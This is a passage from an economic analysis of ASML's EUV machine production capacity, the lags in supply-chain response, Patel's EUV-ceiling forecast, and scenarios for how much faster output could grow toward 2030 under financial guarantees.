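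Its order policy is more ambiguous, because either of two motives could explain it. Dassen said ASML didn't want to accept orders from three customers and then have to tell a fourth that nothing was left. That is plausible, especially as new buyers may appear. KSL mentions Elon Musk's planned TeraFab chip factory as one that could need many advanced tools. Accepting orders on a first-come, first-served basis would also encourage everyone to order more than they needed. But by waiting, ASML can also leave its 2029 and 2030 prices unset while its bargaining position improves.

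Market power may matter most because it means ASML loses little by adding capacity late. Customers waiting for a place in the 2029 queue have no other source of EUV systems.

### Physical limits

Physical limits are the most convincing explanation for ASML's restraint in 2027. The company admitted the shortfall less than three months before the year began, and Fouquet was seeking more capacity mainly for 2028 and later. Deposits, rising prices and eager customers gave ASML strong commercial reasons to build more machines in 2027 if it could.

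It is less clear what limits ASML's output. Fouquet told investors in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the constraint. This seems to conflict with ASML's annual report, which describes Zeiss's capacity as a limit on how many lithography systems ASML can make, and with the long waits for components elsewhere in the industry. These accounts could both be true if suppliers can support the machines ASML currently plans to make but not all the machines its customers want. Some suppliers also had spare capacity left from their failed expansion in 2025. Fouquet also had a reason to be reassuring, since investors would worry more about a problem ASML couldn't fix itself.

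Floor space isn't the immediate limit either. Fouquet said in July that ASML could reach 110 EUV systems in its existing buildings. In 2022 the company planned to have capacity for 90 standard systems by 2025–26, but it expects to ship about 65 in 2026 and build about 85 in 2027. The newer machines may take more work, so the numbers aren't perfectly comparable, but ASML apparently had the space for 90 systems long before it had the people and parts to build them.

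If Fouquet is right about suppliers, the remaining limit on output is mostly ASML's own work of assembling and testing the machines. ASML's plan to shorten assembly times is consistent with this. On the July call, Fouquet said that ASML had the space and knew how to reach the planned numbers, so the main question was how fast it could execute. Spending more would ease this limit only slowly, because new staff have to learn to build one of the most complicated machines in the world.

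The physical limit on ASML's output in 2027 can still be the result of a choice it made in 2025. If it had trained more people and secured more parts that year, it could build more machines now. It didn't because its orders were weak, its customers were cautious, and its monopoly meant it had little to lose by being late. Rational waiting therefore best explains the original decision, with the monopoly as a contributing factor. Fear of a crash probably contributed more through chipmakers and suppliers than through ASML's own board.

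ASML's output over the next two years should test this account. If it builds only about 85 standard EUV systems in 2027 while its suppliers have parts to spare, the shortage of trained staff and assembly time is probably real. If it builds 95 or more, the July target was lower than it needed to be, and ASML was still waiting for demand to become clearer. For 2029, the best evidence will be how quickly ASML equips and staffs the first phase of its new campus. If it starts accepting orders at much higher prices but leaves much of that space empty, the case for market power will be considerably stronger.

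## Estimating how fast output would respond to a takeoff-scale surge

A vendor needs time to decide to expand (the decision lag), then more time to find people, parts and space (the build lag). Even a vendor that decided today to double its output would deliver few extra machines next year. Guarantees mostly shorten the decision lag. If demand were doubling every year, the build lag would matter more.

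### The two lags in practice

ASML took at most about six months to respond to the large orders of late 2025 with its April 2026 plan for 2027. That is quick for one company, but demand for AI chips passes through several. If an AI developer, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each take six months to become convinced before ordering more, Zeiss learns of the surge two years after it began.

Early orders help. In July ASML (2026) reported that it already had a significant number of EUV orders for 2028. On the same call, Dassen said that ASML hadn't seen such early ordering for many years (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Forecasts alone have had less effect. In mid-September, Insider Monkey reported that ASML was already looking beyond 110 EUV systems for 2028, but a month later ASML had still not committed to a number.

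The best recent measure of a build lag is ASML's slow restart of immersion production. On the July call, Dassen attributed the delay to the low numbers ASML had asked Zeiss to prepare for in 2025. The machines were in short supply by January 2026, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and ASML expected output to recover only in the second half of the year. The two companies therefore needed roughly six months to return to a rate they had reached the year before, and going beyond that rate should take longer.

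| What the customer or guarantor offers | Effect on the decision lag | Effect on the build lag |
|---|---|---|
| Down payment on a firm order | Shortens the vendor's | Little, unless the vendor passes the money on |
| Advance payment for parts and training | Shortens it for the companies that receive it | Starts the slowest work earlier |
| Cover for idle capacity at the vendor and its suppliers | Removes most of it at every level | Lets companies hire, build and order parts at the same time |
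| Bonus for early delivery | Little | Pays for overtime and faster shipping |

Cover for idle capacity has the largest effect because Zeiss and the smaller suppliers no longer have to wait for ASML to be convinced. Some delay remains because Zeiss has to finish a cleanroom before it can make lenses there.

### What a vendor can add, and when

| Step | When it adds output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
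| Upgrade machines already in chip factories | Almost at once for software, later for new parts | ASML's upgrade sales in 2026 |
| Assemble machines faster and add shifts | Three to nine months | ASML's 2026 EUV plan rose from at least 60 to about 65 in three months |
| Hire, train and buy more parts, using existing buildings | One to two years | ASML plans about 85 EUV systems in 2027 and 110 in 2028 |
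| Open new buildings | 28 to 40 months after construction starts | ASML's second Eindhoven campus |

Upgrades are the fastest way to raise output because many are software and take little machine time, as Dassen told ASML's interviewer in July. They also need no extra cleanroom space. ASML sells upgrades for every version of its EUV and immersion machines, and customers have asked it to develop more of them sooner.

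The next way to raise output is to assemble machines faster. Between April and July, ASML raised the number of EUV systems it expected to ship in 2026 by about 8%, after six to nine months of work on increasing output. Extra shifts would probably help over a similar period if the parts were available.

A large guarantee signed in December 2026 would do little to raise output in 2027 because parts take too long to arrive. Zeiss needs more than a year to make each lens, so the lenses for most machines due in 2027 must already be in production. If a vendor ordered a component then with a 40-month wait, the longest reported in 2026, it would not arrive until April 2030.

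Training new workers also takes time. ASML can start before it has a new building, but experienced staff have to do the training, which slows their work assembling machines.

Xinhua dates the start of work on ASML's second Eindhoven campus to 8 September 2026, and KSL reports that the first phase will not open before 2029. If it opens that year, construction will have taken 28 to 40 months. Demand that doubles every year grows fivefold in 28 months and tenfold in 40.

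Customers also need factories ready for the tools. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, and in January ASML expected its 2026 sales to depend mainly on how quickly customers finished theirs. Some orders had already slipped to 2027. A guarantor that paid only for tools could end up with EUV systems that had nowhere to be installed, so it would need to know that chipmakers were building the factories to house them.

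### How far ASML's plans are from doubling

The two 30% increases that ASML outlined in July would take its output from about 65 standard EUV systems in 2026 to 110 in 2028. The dozen extra systems it is now considering would raise growth to about 37% a year.

| Standard EUV systems | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's July plan | 65 | 85 | 110 | 30% |
| With a dozen more in 2028 | 65 | 85 | 122 | 37% |
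| Doubling every year | 65 | 130 | 260 | 100% |

The extra dozen systems would close 8% of the gap between 110 and 260 systems a year. If ASML's output grew 30% a year, it would double every 2.6 years and would not reach 260 systems a year until 2032.

Counting machines understates the growth in capacity because newer machines are faster. Dassen said in July that 30% more EUV systems in 2027 would give customers about 45% more wafer capacity than the systems shipped in 2026, or about 12% more per machine on average. Most of this gain is one-off, because ASML was still shipping an older model in early 2026 and expected to run out of it by about the end of the year.

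The next model, at 260 wafers an hour, should be 13% faster than the current one. If every machine ASML shipped in 2028 were that model, each would do about 26% more work than the average machine shipped in 2026. ASML would then need about 206 systems in 2028, instead of 260, to supply four times the wafer capacity it supplied in 2026. It plans for 110, just over half that number. Later gains look smaller, as ASML expects to reach 330 wafers an hour in 2031, or about 8% a year from 2028.

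Machines already in chip factories matter even more, because they keep making chips no matter how slowly ASML expands. Chipmakers had an estimated 250 to 300 EUV systems in early 2026. Adding the 65 due that year to the midpoint gives about 340. ASML's plan for 2027 would expand that fleet by 25%, and its plan for 2028 by another 26%.

ASML has raised the speed of its current EUV model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. If customers got the same 4.5% increase from 300 installed machines, they would gain as much capacity as about 14 new ones would provide, slightly more than the extra dozen ASML is trying to build in 2028. Not every machine can take the same upgrade, but customers wouldn't have to wait two years for the benefit.

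The size of the fleet also makes doubling chip output much harder than doubling tool output. To double their 2027 output of advanced wafers with new machines alone, chipmakers would need another 340 machines, over five times as many as ASML is building this year.

### Patel's forecast of an EUV ceiling

Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made the best-known argument that EUV machines will limit AI. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he predicted that ASML would become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. He expected its output to be about 70 EUV systems in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and only slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion.

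He then worked out how many AI chips those machines could make. AI developers usually measure large chip purchases in gigawatts, the electrical power the chips' data centres can supply. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors needs about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic chips. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The memory and other chips bring the total to roughly 2 million.

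Patel assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Two million passes would therefore keep about 3.4 machines busy for a year, which he rounds to 3.5. He expects chipmakers to have about 700 machines by the end of 2030. If they used all of them for AI, they could make chips for 200 gigawatts of data centres a year.

Patel said this ceiling was completely compatible with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week in 2030. Altman's 52 gigawatts a year would take about a quarter of the machines. The ceiling becomes a problem only when everyone's plans are added together. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year, and Patel guesses that Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. The total is 256 gigawatts a year, not counting the machines needed to make phone chips. But these companies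 are competing for some of the same customers, so they may not all need what they hope to buy.

Four months after the interview, ASML was preparing to build 110 standard EUV systems in 2028, about two years earlier than Patel had forecast. This makes little difference to his ceiling. If ASML carried out its plan and then stayed at 110 a year, chipmakers would have about 755 machines by the end of 2030, only 8% more than he expected. The fleet builds up over many years, so even a large error in one year's forecast changes the total only a little.

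Patel's assumption about speed matters more. He deliberately ignores future improvements, and his figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the speed ASML gives for its current model. Factories presumably run slower than that, partly because some layers need more light, and many installed machines are older. But if the average were 100 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only about 2.5 machines, and 700 machines could supply roughly 275 gigawatts a year. Each new generation of AI chips also does more computing per gigawatt.

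The other half of Patel's argument is about whether suppliers believe the demand forecasts. He says AI developers know how much computing power they want, but Nvidia plans for a little less and its suppliers for less again, with some planning for half. Small cuts are enough to cause a shortage. If four companies along the supply chain each cut the forecast they receive by 10%, the last one prepares for 66% of the original.

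This fits 2025, when TSMC offered Nvidia fewer wafers than Nvidia wanted and ASML prepared for weak immersion sales. It fits October 2026 less well, because by then ASML's customers were sharing forecasts several years ahead and ASML had publicly accepted that it would fall short of demand. Suppliers had become more willing to believe in high demand, although a company planning 30% growth is not preparing for a takeoff.

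Patel also gives a physical reason for the slow response. An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own supply chain: the light source, the optics, the stage that moves the wafer and the stage that moves the pattern. He counts about 18 mirrors in the optics, so ASML needs about 1,170 mirrors for 65 machines and would need about 4,680 for 260. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make them. If that guess is roughly right, Zeiss can't quadruple the team without using many of its experts to train others.

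### Reasons to expect a faster response

ASML has repeatedly beaten low expectations in 2026, including its own. Since April it has raised its EUV plans for both 2026 and 2027, and it found room for 110 systems in buildings it had once expected to hold 90. Because ASML found this much slack in less than a year, it may well find more.

Chipmakers could also use more of their existing machines for AI. Patel estimates that companies will add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making the chips would take about 70 EUV systems, or roughly a quarter of the fleet. The comparison is crude because most of those chips aren't Rubin processors and other countries are building data centres too. But if AI uses about a quarter of the fleet, raising its share to half would double the supply of AI chips without any new EUV machines. Patel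 thinks no more capacity can be taken from phones and PCs, which seems inconsistent with his own figures. Phone and PC makers would resist, and converting a production line takes time, but AI developers could probably outbid them in a takeoff.

High-NA machines might also help. ASML says chipmakers have reported that these could replace three EUV exposures with one and cut the steps in that part of the process from about 100 to 10. Intel was already using them for some of its processors by July 2026. ASML's 2022 plan included capacity for 20 High-NA systems a year by 2027–28. If they ran as fast as standard EUV machines and always saved two exposures out of three, those 20 could do the work of 60 standard machines. They will probably fall well short of that at first, and an analyst on ASML's July call noted that TSMC considered them too expensive.

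Older factories could also add output, since chipmakers can make AI chips with DUV machines alone, using designs from several years ago. Patel accepts that this could happen if computing power became valuable enough, but he thinks the chips would perform much worse than their raw speed would suggest. AI models run across hundreds of chips, and sending data between chips is far slower than moving it within one, so using more chips with less on each would waste a lot of time and power.

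AI could speed up the response. If the surge came from AI improving AI, ASML and Zeiss would also have better tools for scheduling, finding faults and training staff. These might shorten assembly and testing a lot. They would help less with polishing mirrors or pouring concrete, unless robots had improved just as quickly.

Most of these options are fast because they get more chips from existing machines. That also limits them, since AI chip production can't use more than the whole fleet, and a factory can install each upgrade only once. A surge that lasted several years would still need many more new machines.

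### Three cases to 2030

The cases below estimate how many more machines money could buy. All start from 65 standard EUV systems in 2026 and a fleet of 340 at the end of that year. They assume that AI demand keeps growing, that chipmakers have space for every machine, and that other vendors supply enough etching, deposition and inspection tools. They also assume that no machine wears out, and they exclude High-NA systems.

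**Vendors wait for firm orders.** ASML builds 85 systems in 2027 and 110 in 2028, as planned. It doesn't accept orders for 2029 and 2030 until late 2027, and neither ASML nor its suppliers hire much before then. Output grows only 10% in 2029, because the existing halls are nearly full and the new campus has few trained staff. It grows 20% in 2030 as the campus fills up.

**Large down payments arrive now.** Customers pay in December 2026 for machines due as late as 2030, and ASML passes enough of the money on to its suppliers. The payments come too late to change output in 2027, but ASML commits to the extra dozen systems in 2028, trains staff for the new campus before it opens, and keeps growing at 30% a year.

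**A solvent guarantor covers all idle capacity.** From January 2027, ASML and its suppliers don't have to worry about building too much. ASML adds five systems to its 2027 output, the same increase it managed during 2026. Its existing halls limit it to 130 systems in 2028. After that, output grows by 50% a year. A vendor could achieve this in one year by doubling its assembly staff if new workers were half as productive as experienced ones, the ratio Anderson and colleagues assumed for machine tools. The campus would have to open early in 2029 and expand again for 2030.

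| EUV systems built | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Fleet at end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for firm orders | 85 | 110 | 121 | 145 | 656 |
| Down payments now | 85 | 122 | 159 | 206 | 706 |
| All idle capacity covered | 90 | 130 | 195 | 293 | 755 |
| Doubling every year | 130 | 260 | 520 | 1,040 | 1,250 |

By 2030, the full guarantee doubles ASML's output compared with waiting. But if vendors waited, output in 2030 would be 895 systems below the level it would reach by doubling every year. The full guarantee closes only about 17% of that gap, and down payments close about 7%.

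Chip output would rise later still, because ASML ships each machine in pieces, and reassembling and testing it at the customer's factory takes many months. Most of the chips made in 2030 would therefore come from machines built by the end of 2029. With the full guarantee, chipmakers would have only 15% more of those machines than if vendors had waited. On Patel's figures, that would raise maximum chip output in 2030 from 187 gigawatts' worth to 216.

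The growth rates for 2029 and 2030 are guesses, and the 50% is the least certain. If the guarantee let ASML double its output in both years, it would build 520 systems in 2030 and close 42% of the gap. Those 520 systems would still be only half of what doubling from 2026 requires, because ASML would not make up for its slower growth in 2027 and 2028.

The waiting case may be too pessimistic, because ASML already takes large deposits and so is somewhere between the first two cases today. If it grew output 30% a year without further help, it would build about 186 systems in 2030, and the full guarantee would close only about 13% of the remaining gap.

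The guarantee could still be a bargain. It would pay for about 148 more slots in 2030 than waiting would. If demand disappeared just as those slots opened, the cost would be about €21 billion, based on the earlier estimate of €15.5 billion for 110 slots. Patel puts the cost of one gigawatt of AI data centre at about $50 billion, more than twice as much. Making the chips for that gigawatt takes only about $1.2 billion of machines. AI developers and cloud companies could afford to pay for capacity that might go unused. To get many more machines before 2030, they would have to sign very soon and pay the mirror makers as well as ASML.
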